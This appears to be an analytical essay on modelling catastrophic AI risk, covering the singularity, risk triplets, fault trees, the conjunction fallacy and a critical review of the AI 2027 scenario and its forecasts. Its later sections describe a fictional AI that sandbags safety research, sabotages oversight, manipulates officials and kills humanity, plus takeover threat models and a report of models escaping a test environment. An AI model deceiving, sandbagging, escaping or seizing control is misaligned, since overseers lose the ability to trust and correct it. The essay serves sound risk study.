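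The distinction exposes a weak step in some arguments about superintelligence. Everitt and colleagues use a definition on which intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They infer that when two agents with very different intelligence have conflicting goals, the more intelligent one will typically succeed. This follows almost directly from the definition, because an agent that kept failing to achieve its goals wouldn't count as intelligent. But the same definition makes test scores and mathematical proofs only indirect evidence that an AI is intelligent. A writer who measures AI's progress by its capability and then draws conclusions about its power has switched between two meanings of "intelligence".

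In one of its several answers, the AI Futures Project mocks the complaint that intelligence has no single scale by pointing out that size doesn't either. A long thin snake may or may not be "bigger" than a person, but a jumbo jet certainly is. This is a fair defence of the word "superintelligence", but it doesn't show how the AI would get steel or permits.

Its other, more relevant answer is that people will hand over the power themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect caution to slow the use of AI wherever mistakes have serious consequences. The AI Futures Project thinks the boldest users will determine how quickly AI is adopted, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. AI companies would adopt their own systems fastest, and a superintelligence could then help them overcome other obstacles,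 for instance by influencing officials to reduce bureaucracy.

The figure for doctors shows how quickly people let AI influence important decisions, but not that they have given up the power to overrule it, since a doctor who asks it for a second opinion still writes the prescription. The two sides also disagree about whether a superintelligence could talk officials into removing the obstacles. On the other hand, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI "are (and should be)" external, and they call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. People have to maintain such limits and could abandon them.

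Although the distinction doesn't establish that the risk is small, it divides a question about the future beyond the singularity into parts. People can study some of these now, such as how much money, computing power and authority AI systems have, and who could take these away. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly treats society's capacity to control AI as a separate quantity, which may grow more slowly than AI's capabilities. It concludes that even a widening gap between the two would not by itself show that a catastrophe would follow.

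### Influencing how it starts

Vinge thought that people could affect a future they could not foresee. He believed that competition made the singularity inevitable if it was possible at all, but he added that "we are the initiators" and that small things can trigger the largest avalanche. He therefore thought people could choose starting conditions that made a good result more likely.

In an interview for Roland Berger's *Should we fear AI and singularity?* (2018), he said that the speed of the transition was perhaps the most dangerous issue. A soft takeoff lasting years or decades would give planners "time to guess which way to jump", while a hard takeoff might take months or even hours. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), he compared a hard takeoff to a natural disaster and thought it might be beyond rational planning.

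Vinge's advice to nudge the starting conditions is useful only if we can know something about how they affect what happens after the singularity. Otherwise, we have no reason to prefer one start to another. Vinge partly acknowledged this when he wrote that the right nudge might not be clear. Deep Blue's programmers chose its goal, so they knew its moves would tend towards winning, which suggests that we could predict something about a machine's behaviour from its goals. But they could write the goal into the program and check it against thousands of finished games, and nobody has an equally dependable way to give a superhuman machine its goals.

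A slower transition is easier to justify, because extra time lets people notice and correct mistakes, whatever they turn out to be. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience for much the same reason. They want institutions that can respond to harms nobody foresaw. They reject the singularity, but they too see a limit to how far ahead people can predict. They argue that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but that trying to predict computers would have been futile.

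### Very small chances of very great harm

The philosopher Vincent Müller takes a different approach to this unpredictability, arguing in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that the stakes justify discussing even a very unlikely singularity. With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million deaths on average, even before counting future generations. Everitt and colleagues argue similarly, using the example of a city that puts up earthquake-safe buildings even though an earthquake is unlikely.

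But engineers have records of earthquakes and know how buildings collapse. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, objects that the case for danger from superintelligence seems to rest on "mere logical possibility". Many other disasters are logically possible too. Before acting on a possible disaster, people need an estimate of the risk and enough understanding of the cause to design a response. The article argues that they have these for climate change and gene editing but not for superintelligence.

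Part of this argument is outdated. The article dates from a period when AI's great successes were Atari games and Go, and it relied on AI having neither general reasoning nor a loop of self-improvement. It also says that a meaningful probability is hard to calculate and then calls it "exceedingly small", which is inconsistent. But its central point still holds, because multiplying a probability by a huge harm doesn't help anyone choose when the probability is so uncertain. If the chance of extinction could be anything from one in a hundred to one in a trillion, the expected number of deaths could be anything from 80 million to less than one.

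Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if nobody knows whether its true probability is zero. They regard catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues the wrong goals with disastrous results, as the most speculative risk they discuss, and they put nuclear war in a different category. The AI Futures Project answers that nobody has an objective probability for nuclear war either. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. The AI Futures Project also recalls that in early March 2020, some people dismissed a COVID-19 pandemic as too speculative because it depended on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread.

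The comparison with COVID-19 is a strong argument against waiting for certainty. But the people who were right in March 2020 had a model to act on, even though it was uncertain. They expected a virus that was spreading quickly in one place to do the same elsewhere. If the singularity were a strict prediction horizon, we would have no model to act on.

Müller's argument also provides no way to decide what to do. If the chance of extinction is 1%, a safeguard that lowers it to 0.9% saves eight million lives on average, but one that backfires and raises it to 1.1% causes eight million deaths on average. High stakes are a reason to look hard for the right measure, but they increase the harm a wrong one would do by just as much.

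### Which questions stay open

How much of the risk can be analysed depends on how unpredictable the future beyond the singularity is. If nothing about it could be predicted, even Yudkowsky's forecast would fail, since it depends on knowing that the machine has goals and is good at achieving them. On his milder version, analysts can say that a conflict with a superintelligence would probably go badly, but not which harms would come first, how people would live afterwards or what the total risk is. A precise figure for the chance of catastrophe in the century after a singularity would mostly reflect its author's assumptions.

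Physical limits still hold beyond the singularity. A superintelligence would need energy, and it couldn't predict the path of a ball in a pinball machine much better than a human could.

The most useful questions are about the period before any singularity, when some very serious harms could already occur. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose varying degrees of control to AI far below superintelligence, and that losing it at one level need not mean losing it at a more important one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most leading developers now test new models for abilities that could contribute to loss of control, such as deceiving people about their aims. When OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment in July, investigators could ask how the models had got out, what they could reach and how quickly the company could stop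 them, without having to predict the world after a singularity.

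## What does a concrete scenario add to risk analysis, and what does it cost?

Analysts of nuclear power stations have long had to describe accidents that have never happened. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed a definition of risk that suits this kind of work. They hold that a risk analysis answers three questions:

- What can happen?
- How likely is it?
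- If it does happen, what are the consequences?

The three answers form a triplet (s, p, x), where s is a scenario, p is its probability and x is the damage. If a factory could have a small fire, a large fire or a chemical leak, its risk is a list of three triplets. Risk analysts still work this way. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, cites the 1981 paper and describes quantitative analysis as computing the probabilities and consequences of failure scenarios.

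Kaplan and Garrick use "probability" to mean a degree of confidence, so they can assign a probability to an event that has never occurred. That confidence depends on what a person knows. They mention a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have seen no risk in reaching for his letters, but anyone who knew about the snake would have.

Kaplan and Garrick think that defining risk as probability times consequence, as people often do, loses too much information. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is a very different prospect from the certainty of one death, even though both come to one death on average. They prefer to draw a curve that gives, for each amount of damage, the chance of suffering at least that much. Since analysts are usually unsure of the probabilities, the full answer is a family of curves with different degrees of confidence.

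"A singularity occurs" supplies no part of a triplet. It isn't a scenario of harm, because one of the two prospects Eden found could lead to human extinction and the other to the end of disease. Kaplan and Garrick allow a scenario to stand for a category of events, such as "pipe break" for breaks of many sizes, but the damage from those breaks differs only slightly from one to the next. No single value of the damage, x, could describe both extinction and the end of disease. The probability also depends on what "singularity" means. It is zero for a literal blow-up, if physics rules out infinities. For a break in the history of mathematics, Woit would put it at one, because he thinks the break has already happened.

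Kaplan and Garrick distinguish between a hazard, which is a source of danger, and a risk. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it is great in a rowing boat and small in a liner. Very rapid AI progress may also be a hazard. To get from that hazard to a risk, an analyst has to say who is exposed, what protects them, and what could harm them.

### A laboratory that outruns its own reviewers

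*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that step-by-step accounts of that kind have been scarce for AI. The following example is modest, and all its numbers are invented.

The scenario is set in 2027 and 2028 and involves an AI laboratory, its managers, its safety reviewers, a criminal group and the operator of a power grid. The laboratory's AI agents become able to design and run most of its experiments, so it has a new model ready every four weeks. A full safety review takes ten weeks, and the reviewers can do only one at a time, so they can fully test only five of the thirteen models the laboratory produces in a year.

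The managers worry about competitors and release a model that has had only some of the tests. Nobody at the laboratory has noticed that the model can break into the control systems of power stations. Criminals find out and attack a grid. At least a million people lose electricity for more than a day, at a cost of $20 billion.

Each chance in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The last column shows what changes if the laboratory forbids releasing any model before a full review. The chance of an early release falls to 10% rather than zero because managers sometimes break rules.

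| Step | Warning sign | Point of intervention | Chance | With the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers fall behind | A growing queue of untested models | Hire reviewers or slow the research | 50% | 50% |
| Managers release a partly tested model | Exceptions to the testing policy | Forbid release before a full review | 40% | 10% |
| The model has an unnoticed ability to attack power stations | Rising scores on other hacking tests | Run the most important tests first | 30% | 30% |
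| Criminals use it before the laboratory withdraws it | Suspicious requests from customers | Monitor use and block accounts | 20% | 20% |
| The attack causes the blackout | Failed attacks on other grids | Keep manual controls | 25% | 25% |
| All five | | | 0.3% | 0.075% |

The rule removes about half of the risk, rather than three quarters, when fully tested models are also counted. If managers don't release a partly tested model, they release a fully tested one, and a full review can also miss the ability. Suppose this happens 5% of the time. Without the rule, this second path adds 50% × 60% × 5% × 20% × 25%, or 0.075%, for a total of 0.375%. With the rule, more models take the second path, so its risk rises to about 0.11%, and the total is about 0.19%.

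Monitoring customers closely enough to halve the chance that criminals use the model in time would reduce the risk just as much, because both paths depend on that step. An analyst who had written only that "capabilities may outrun safety" could not have compared the two measures, or noticed that relying on a single scenario exaggerated the benefit of one of them.

In Kaplan and Garrick's form, the blackout is the triplet (blackout, 0.375%, $20 billion). The same steps give a second triplet for an attack that the grid operator stops, with a chance of 1.125% and a cost of, say, $200 million. Multiplying each cost by its probability and adding the results gives an average loss of about $77 million. That figure would mislead an insurer who took it for a typical loss, since the most likely loss is zero and the worst is $20 billion.

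A scenario has a clear scope if a stranger could tell which events belong to it and, when the period ends, whether it has happened. This one covers a single laboratory, two years and one kind of harm. It excludes a blackout in March 2029 and any blackout caused by another laboratory's model. The 0.375% is therefore only part of the risk from this laboratory, and of the risk from AI overall.

The probabilities in such an analysis are rough. If each of the five in the first column could be half or double the stated figure, the chance of the blackout by that path could be anything from 0.009% to 9.6%, a thousandfold range. The comparison between safeguards is more reliable. Whether the rule halves the risk depends only on how often managers release models early and how often each kind of review misses the ability, because the other three steps change both totals by the same factor.

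In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that two models might give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank the possible interventions in the same order. For many decisions, they argue, the ranking matters more. They also think that building a model is useful before anyone puts numbers in it, because it exposes assumptions and shows which steps an attacker would find hardest.

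### Drawing the paths as a tree

The example has two paths that share most of their steps, and a realistic analysis might have dozens. Engineers track them with a fault tree, working backwards from the outcome they fear, called the top event, through its possible causes. An AND gate joins conditions that must all hold, while an OR gate joins alternatives, any one of which is enough. In the example, a partial review OR a full one can miss the ability, and the blackout requires that unnoticed ability AND criminals who use it successfully.

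Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a superintelligence that takes control from humanity and causes a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

- recursive self-improvement can produce a superintelligence;
- someone builds a "seed AI" that can start the process;
- efforts to contain the AI fail;
- human attempts to give it safe goals fail;
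- it does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Each condition then branches into its own causes. For example, a seed AI could be a new design or an emulation of a human brain, and an emulation requires scanning the brain, converting the scan to digital form and running the result. Barrett and Baum also mark where people could intervene. Review boards could stop dangerous projects or require them to contain their AI. An intelligence explosion appears in the tree as one of six kinds of takeoff, so a reader who doubts it would happen can lower one number and keep the rest of the analysis.

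At one point, Barrett and Baum could not decide which gate to draw, so they labelled it "AND/OR?". Developers might make an AI's goals safe before it starts improving itself, or correct them during the process. If either measure is enough, a catastrophe requires both to fail, but if the AI needs both, either failure is enough. If each measure independently fails 30% of the time, the chance of unsafe goals is 9% in the first case and 51% in the second. Finding out which case is true may therefore be worth more than improving either 30% estimate.

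The tree also reveals a moral disagreement. Barrett and Baum assume, for the sake of the analysis, that humanity's losing control of its future would not in itself be a catastrophe. Someone who considers that loss a catastrophe can delete the three conditions about goals and deterrence. If each of the six conditions had a 50% chance once the earlier ones held, this would raise the probability of catastrophe from 1.6% to 12.5%. Two people who said only that they feared the singularity might never discover this disagreement.

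Barrett and Baum leave the probabilities out because many are so uncertain. They argue that analysing this catastrophe is not fundamentally different from analysing other technological catastrophes. The method is broadly the same, but reactor analysts can also use records of failed pumps and valves.

### More routes and fewer premises

Every path in Barrett and Baum's tree passes through superintelligence. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, thinks writers have concentrated too much on one story, in which a research group builds an AGI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. People who know only that story may overlook other dangers. Relying on it also gives critics an easy target, because they can rightly say that each of its many details is doubtful.

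Sotala therefore divides the story into parts and lists alternatives for each. An AI might become dangerous through an intelligence explosion, or it might be only moderately clever overall but very good at biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people. It might escape, or its owners might release it to keep up with competitors. It might also stay officially confined to advising a company, where nobody dares to reject its advice because it has never been wrong. In one of the resulting scenarios, several fairly weak AIs each attack early, expecting to lose, because a stronger rival may soon leave them no chance. People eventually contain them, but only after catastrophic damage.

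Some of the alternatives involve no discontinuity. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) separates two arguments for expecting a catastrophe, and refuting the first would not refute the second. In the first, AGIs suddenly become far more numerous or intelligent. In the second, people hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer replace the machines, a process close to what later writers call gradual disempowerment.

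*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives the general rule that a disaster requiring several conditions at once can be no more probable than the least probable of them. If any one of the conditions would be enough to cause the disaster, it is at least as probable as the most probable condition. For example, three independent routes with a 10% chance each give a combined chance of about 27%, and completely refuting one of them lowers that only to 19%.

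The chance that at least one of the three routes succeeds ranges from 10%, if all three would succeed in exactly the same circumstances, to 30%, if no two could happen together. Most of Sotala's routes require an AI whose goals conflict with its makers', so a reliable way of preventing such conflicts would make all of those routes less likely.

Another way to deal with a doubtful story is to remove the doubtful parts. Like Dubber and Lazar, Nintil complains in *Set Sail For Fail?* that writers on AI risk rarely explain how an AI would defeat humanity. When they do, they often rely on self-replicating nanotechnology, recursive self-improvement or superhuman persuasion. Many readers find these preposterous and reject the whole argument. Nintil recommends using only "the minimal set of premises required" for the conclusion. Yudkowsky's idea of Vingean uncertainty is that people can foresee a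 superior mind's success but not its methods. Nintil suspects this idea has discouraged writers from discussing specific scenarios, since there seems little point in working out how an AI would win if it will always find a way.

The essay therefore supposes that advanced nanotechnology is impossible, that an AI can persuade people no better than the best human con artist, and that it can improve itself only a little. The AI's remaining advantages are speed, memory and skill at planning. Nintil asks the reader to imagine that everyone at Google could communicate by telepathy, remember whatever they liked and think a hundred times faster. Nintil argues that, given enough time, such a company could threaten humanity's existence, and so could an AI with similar advantages.

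If that is right, people can take AI risk seriously without believing in an intelligence explosion, and can choose safeguards without first settling the argument about the singularity. But the Nintil essay weakens only the assumptions about what the AI can do. It also assumes that safety research has failed and that someone has given the AI the goal of making Earth uninhabitable. Many sceptics would dispute those assumptions before they disputed nanotechnology. The essay shows that a hostile AI could be dangerous without science-fiction powers, but not that anyone is likely to build one.

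### Why detail is persuasive

Each premise added to a story makes it less probable, or at best leaves its probability unchanged. If each of five steps has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has only a 33% chance. Even so, extra detail often makes a story more convincing.

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* with a fictional woman, Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

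Tversky and Kahneman tried hard to eliminate the error. In case some students had taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist, they changed the wording to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", but 57% of a new group still rated the detailed statement as more likely. When they asked people which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the detailed one.

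Training in statistics helped only when the comparison was obvious. Among doctoral students in decision science, 85% made the mistake when they ranked both statements within a longer list. In a simpler test, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the mistake when they rated the statements.

Experts also made this mistake in their own field. Tversky and Kahneman gave physicians descriptions of patients and asked them to rank possible symptoms by likelihood. On average, 91% thought a patient was more likely to have an unusual symptom together with a typical one than to have the unusual symptom at all. People made the same mistake when forecasting sport. In October 1980, 93 people ranked possible outcomes if the tennis champion Björn Borg reached the next Wimbledon final, and 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the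 first set.

*Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on this research, describes an experiment about world politics. One group judged the chance that two countries would suspend diplomatic relations, and another judged the chance of an invasion and a suspension. Neither group saw the other's statement, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a suspension without an invasion. The essay suggests counting the details in a favourite futurist's predictions. Readers of a long story such as *AI 2027* may find it more believable than the bare claim that AI will cause a catastrophe this decade, though the claim must be at least as probable as the story.

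Tversky and Kahneman also found that people make this mistake much less often when they count cases instead of judging probabilities. An analyst can present the blackout scenario as counts. Of 10,000 imaginary laboratories, 5,000 have reviewers who fall behind. At 2,000 of these, managers release a partly tested model. In 600 of those cases the model has the unnoticed ability, in 120 criminals use it, and in 30 the attack causes a blackout. Readers can then see that each added detail removes at least half of the remaining cases.

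Multiplying probabilities can also mislead in the opposite direction, because splitting a danger into enough steps can make it look remote. Ten steps at 80% each give an overall chance of only 11%. That figure is right if each 80% assumes the earlier steps have happened, but people often estimate each step separately. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. If all ten steps depended on one ability and always succeeded or failed together, the overall chance would be 80%. Most current models treat the steps as independent, which is rarely justified according to the workshop paper. Accounting for dependence takes a lot of work, because five quantities have ten pairs that might be related, and ten quantities have forty-five.

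More detail can also give a false sense of accuracy, since an estimate built from thirty guesses may look more scientific than one built from three. The results are especially hard to check because no AI catastrophe has happened, and the models are meant to help prevent one. Insurers, by contrast, can compare their flood models with flood records. Analysts can at least change each guess in turn to see how much the answer moves, which shows where better evidence would help most but not whether the model describes the world correctly.

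### The scenarios that nobody has imagined

Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large American analysis published in 1975, worried less about the accidents it listed than about the ones nobody had thought of. The same objection applies to every list of scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick accept it, and suggest adding a row called "other" and estimating its probability in the same way as the rest. There is always some evidence about this row, namely that nothing in it has happened yet, since any scenario that had happened would have its own row.

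A clean record is much stronger evidence of safety for reactors than for AI. If some unforeseen kind of reactor accident happened on average once in every 100 years of operation, the chance of seeing none in 500 years of operation, spread over many reactors, would be less than 1%. A clean record of that length would therefore be reassuring. If laboratories run largely by AI suffered an unforeseen disaster on average once every ten years, the chance of a first year without one would be about 90%. A clean first year would therefore be weak evidence of safety, and by the second year the laboratories might have very different AI.

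Kaplan and Garrick also point out that the objection applies to every option. A country that decides against nuclear power must get its electricity in some other way, which will have unforeseen dangers too. So an incomplete list is not by itself a reason to stop or to continue, but it does limit how people can use the total. Jackson and colleagues report a concern at the workshop that many current methods give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can help a regulator compare safeguards, but a laboratory that shows its listed scenarios have a combined chance of less than 1% has not shown that its risk is less than 1%.

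The best argument for keeping a broad concept alongside concrete scenarios is that the scenarios leave out dangers nobody has imagined. In 1900, a careful list of the dangers of physics research would not have included nuclear weapons, but a vaguer warning that physics might one day produce weapons beyond anything then known would have been right. If AI makes research many times faster, discoveries that nobody has foreseen will arrive sooner, and some may be dangerous.

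An analyst can restate Vinge's prediction horizon in these terms, as the claim that after a certain date most of the probability belongs in the "other" row. That claim is a reason to distrust a long list of detailed scenarios for the 2040s and to spend some of the budget on general precautions.

But it can't be used to decide how to spend the rest of the budget, because the "other" row doesn't describe what would happen, and its consequences could be almost anything. The broad concept also doesn't have to be the singularity. "Very rapid AI progress" would serve the same purpose without suggesting infinity, and Barrett and Baum used branches labelled "other" throughout their tree instead.

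### Planning for several futures

Scenario planners describe several plausible futures and ask how well each policy would work in all of them, without trying to decide which one will come true. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI strategy, recommends this approach because forecasts about AI have been poor. Predictions in a 2019 Metaculus tournament only narrowly beat chance. In another tournament, skilled forecasters and specialists debated for months and still disagreed widely about the risk of extinction from AI.

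This approach largely avoids the problem of persuasive detail, because a planner need not believe that any one story is likely. It can also help with omitted scenarios, because a measure that works in many different futures is more likely to work in one that nobody described. In the blackout example, the rule against early release works only at one laboratory. Manual controls at power stations would help whichever laboratory's model the criminals used, and even if they used no AI. Nintil recommends investing in resilience as well as in safer AI, arguing that AI's chances of defeating humanity are not fixed.

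The number of possible futures quickly becomes unmanageable as scenarios include more features. Convergence Analysis describes Hua and Belfield's study of European competition law, which chose five features of AI development with three to six possible values each. These combine into 486 futures, so they judged the law against each feature separately. This method misses how the features interact. For example, people might prefer AGI to arrive in twenty years if making it safe is hard, but in five years if making it safe is easy.

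Kilian and colleagues described possible futures using fourteen features, which combine in more than fifteen million ways. They surveyed experts about each feature and used a computer to find the four futures that best represented the answers. This makes the problem manageable, but planners are again relying on expert forecasts, and they tried scenario planning because those forecasts were unreliable.

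It is also hard to choose a policy without probabilities. If one policy works best in three of four futures and another works best in the fourth, the choice depends partly on how likely the fourth is. Convergence Analysis accepts this, and presents scenario planning as a complement to forecasting and a way to identify which forecasts would be useful.

The case for scenario planning rests more on its logic than on its results. The failures of forecasting are a reason to try another method, but they don't show that scenario planning improves decisions. Supporters often cite the oil company Shell, whose planners had considered a sharp rise in oil prices before the 1973 crisis, but one company's success may have been luck, and oil prices had risen and fallen before. A proper test would compare many organisations that used scenario planning with similar ones that did not. For AI catastrophes,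 nobody could complete that test until some of the organisations had failed to prevent one.

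## Which scenarios have been proposed, and how well specified are they?

Few accounts of an AI catastrophe name the actors and dates as precisely as *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* describes, mostly month by month, how an American company automates its own research and loses control of the resulting AI. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland is a highly ranked competitive forecaster. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. They called predicting superhuman AI an "impossible task", but thought dated predictions would let people check years later who had been right.

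### A takeover in dated steps

The story begins in 2025 with AI agents that are useful but unreliable. A fictional company called OpenBrain concentrates on models that can speed up AI research. By early 2026 they help it improve its algorithms 50% faster, so a week's work brings a week and a half's progress. China, which is short of chips, gathers them in one huge data centre and steals OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. A month later OpenBrain has a model that programs better than any person, and runs 200,000 copies of it. *AI 2027* then has these milestones:

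| Milestone | Date | Pace of algorithmic progress, compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than the best programmers | March 2027 | 4 times |
| AI better than the best AI researchers | August 2027 | 25 times |
| AI vastly better than the best AI researchers | November 2027 | 250 times |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

In the scenario, about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the other half from computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate. In June 2027, for instance, algorithms improve ten times as fast as they would without AI, but overall progress is only about five times as fast.

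In the scenario AI 2027, nobody at the fictional company OpenBrain wants its AI to turn against people. The AI's training mostly rewards success at hard tasks. Some of it rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of subjects the trainers can't tell honest answers from ones that only look honest. By September 2027, a model called Agent-4 has the goals that served it best in training, not the ones OpenBrain wrote down. It starts to sabotage research that might expose it. An older model discovers that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when random noise disrupts its workings, as if it had been doing badly on purpose.

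Someone leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas and European leaders demand a pause, but a Chinese laboratory is only two months behind, and an oversight committee votes 6 to 4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4's interests. The successor becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials and persuades the American armed forces that they need its weapons. In 2029 it makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart that harms humanity. In mid-2030 the AI that replaces them both kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

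In a second ending, OpenBrain slows down, brings in outside researchers and switches to models whose reasoning people can read. It builds an obedient superintelligence, but a small committee of executives and officials controls it, and the world does well only because the committee uses its power kindly.

One part of this scenario, from March to December 2027, describes an intelligence explosion. Readers who doubt that part can still ask whether a foreign state could steal a laboratory's best model, or how much evidence of sabotage a committee should need before it stops using a model.

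The scenario is also easy to check until the end of 2027. After that it becomes much harder, because everything in the story seems to go well. Medicine can cure most diseases, poverty ends, and people laugh at those who predicted disaster. A peaceful and prosperous 2029 would therefore be consistent both with a safe AI and with one that was waiting to turn against people. The best evidence against the story would have to come earlier, from inside the laboratories. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the first AIs to automate research might still reason in English that mostly reflects their actual thinking, which would make bad goals much easier to notice and the story "importantly different and more optimistic".

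### Where the dates came from

The forecast of a superhuman programmer relies on METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. In the scenario, each doubling takes less time than the last, so that by March 2027 AI can do programming tasks that would take a skilled person years, with 80% reliability. The forecast depends on this acceleration, because a steady four-month doubling would lengthen the horizon only 64-fold in two years, for example from one hour to eight working days.

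If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after forty months. Today's abilities then have little effect on the timing. Starting from a horizon of one minute instead of one hour would delay a horizon of 2,000 hours, or about a working year, by only six months. If the horizon instead doubled every four months, the delay would be two years. The date therefore depends heavily on how quickly the doubling time shrinks, which is hard to measure.

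For each later milestone, the forecasters estimated how long people would take to reach it without AI, then adjusted for the speed-up from AI. A step that would take people four years takes one year at four times the pace and about two months at 25 times. They thought the year-long progression to superintelligence could plausibly be five times faster or slower, taking between ten weeks and five years.

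The main technical criticism came from titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He worked through the roughly 300 lines of code behind the forecast and argued that the case for ever-shorter doublings was conceptually weak. He also found that the curve the team had shown the public didn't match the one in its simulations, as *The practical value of flawed models* recounts.

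In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters admitted a few outright errors but rejected most of the criticisms, and argued that modelling combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. But when they corrected the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, the median date for a superhuman programmer in one version of the model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. That 27-month delay is longer than the time between the scenario's publication and the date it gives for a superhuman programmer. A model this sensitive can still help people see which assumptions matter, but it gives little support for forecasting a particular year.

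The team (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) later also conceded, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what horizon would amount to fully automated programming, or whether any finite horizon would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the laboratories' programmers.

The team first chose the year 2027 on the basis of Kokotajlo's own forecast and did much of the modelling afterwards, so the date did not come mainly from this model. By the time the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo had moved his median to 2028. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more readable, suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that he saw about an 80% chance of events moving more slowly.

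The most likely single year could still be 2027. Suppose a forecaster gives 5% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over the following decades. The cumulative probability doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2029, so a planner who took 2027 as the expected date would be almost three years early.

### The predictions and the record

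Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the first year of the AI 2027 scenario with actual events. They found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. For example, AI agents that could book things for people appeared in mid-2025 but had trouble attracting users, while programming agents spread quickly.

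The individual predictions varied in accuracy. The scenario had AI scoring 85% on a well-known programming test by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. It predicted annual revenue of $18 billion for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Valuations of $500 billion came in October instead of June. Progress on METR's time horizon was slightly ahead of the forecast when compared with a corrected curve, but a third behind when compared with the faulty curve the team first published.

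The total depends on how people combine the results. When Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions by subject, they got between 58% and 66%. When they counted each prediction separately, the average was 75% and the median 84%. They preferred the lower figures, which counts in their favour because forecasters may be tempted to mark their own work generously.

In February, AI's speedup of software research was among the measures that lagged behind the scenario, but by November it seemed to be ahead. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which they put five months ahead of the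 scenario.

The lead may be smaller. In the scenario, AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress shortly before January 2027 and triples it that month. If algorithms make up half of all progress, overall progress runs at 1.5 and then 2 times the normal pace. By this rough conversion, a figure of 1.7 in November 2026 is about on schedule.

Other events fit the scenario less well. In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team doesn't find until January 2027 that a model might be able to escape and survive on its own, and the model hasn't done so. Real OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026, though they didn't go on to operate independently. The scenario also has one company pulling away from its rivals as its AI does more of the research, but Google DeepMind, which many people had dismissed, caught up with the leaders' public models in the autumn. The theft of a model, the superhuman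 programmer and everything after them have not happened yet.

### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's estimate quickly changed the team's minds. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had moved Kokotajlo's median for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. Until November he gave only even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Now all the forecasters expect one in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI down. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

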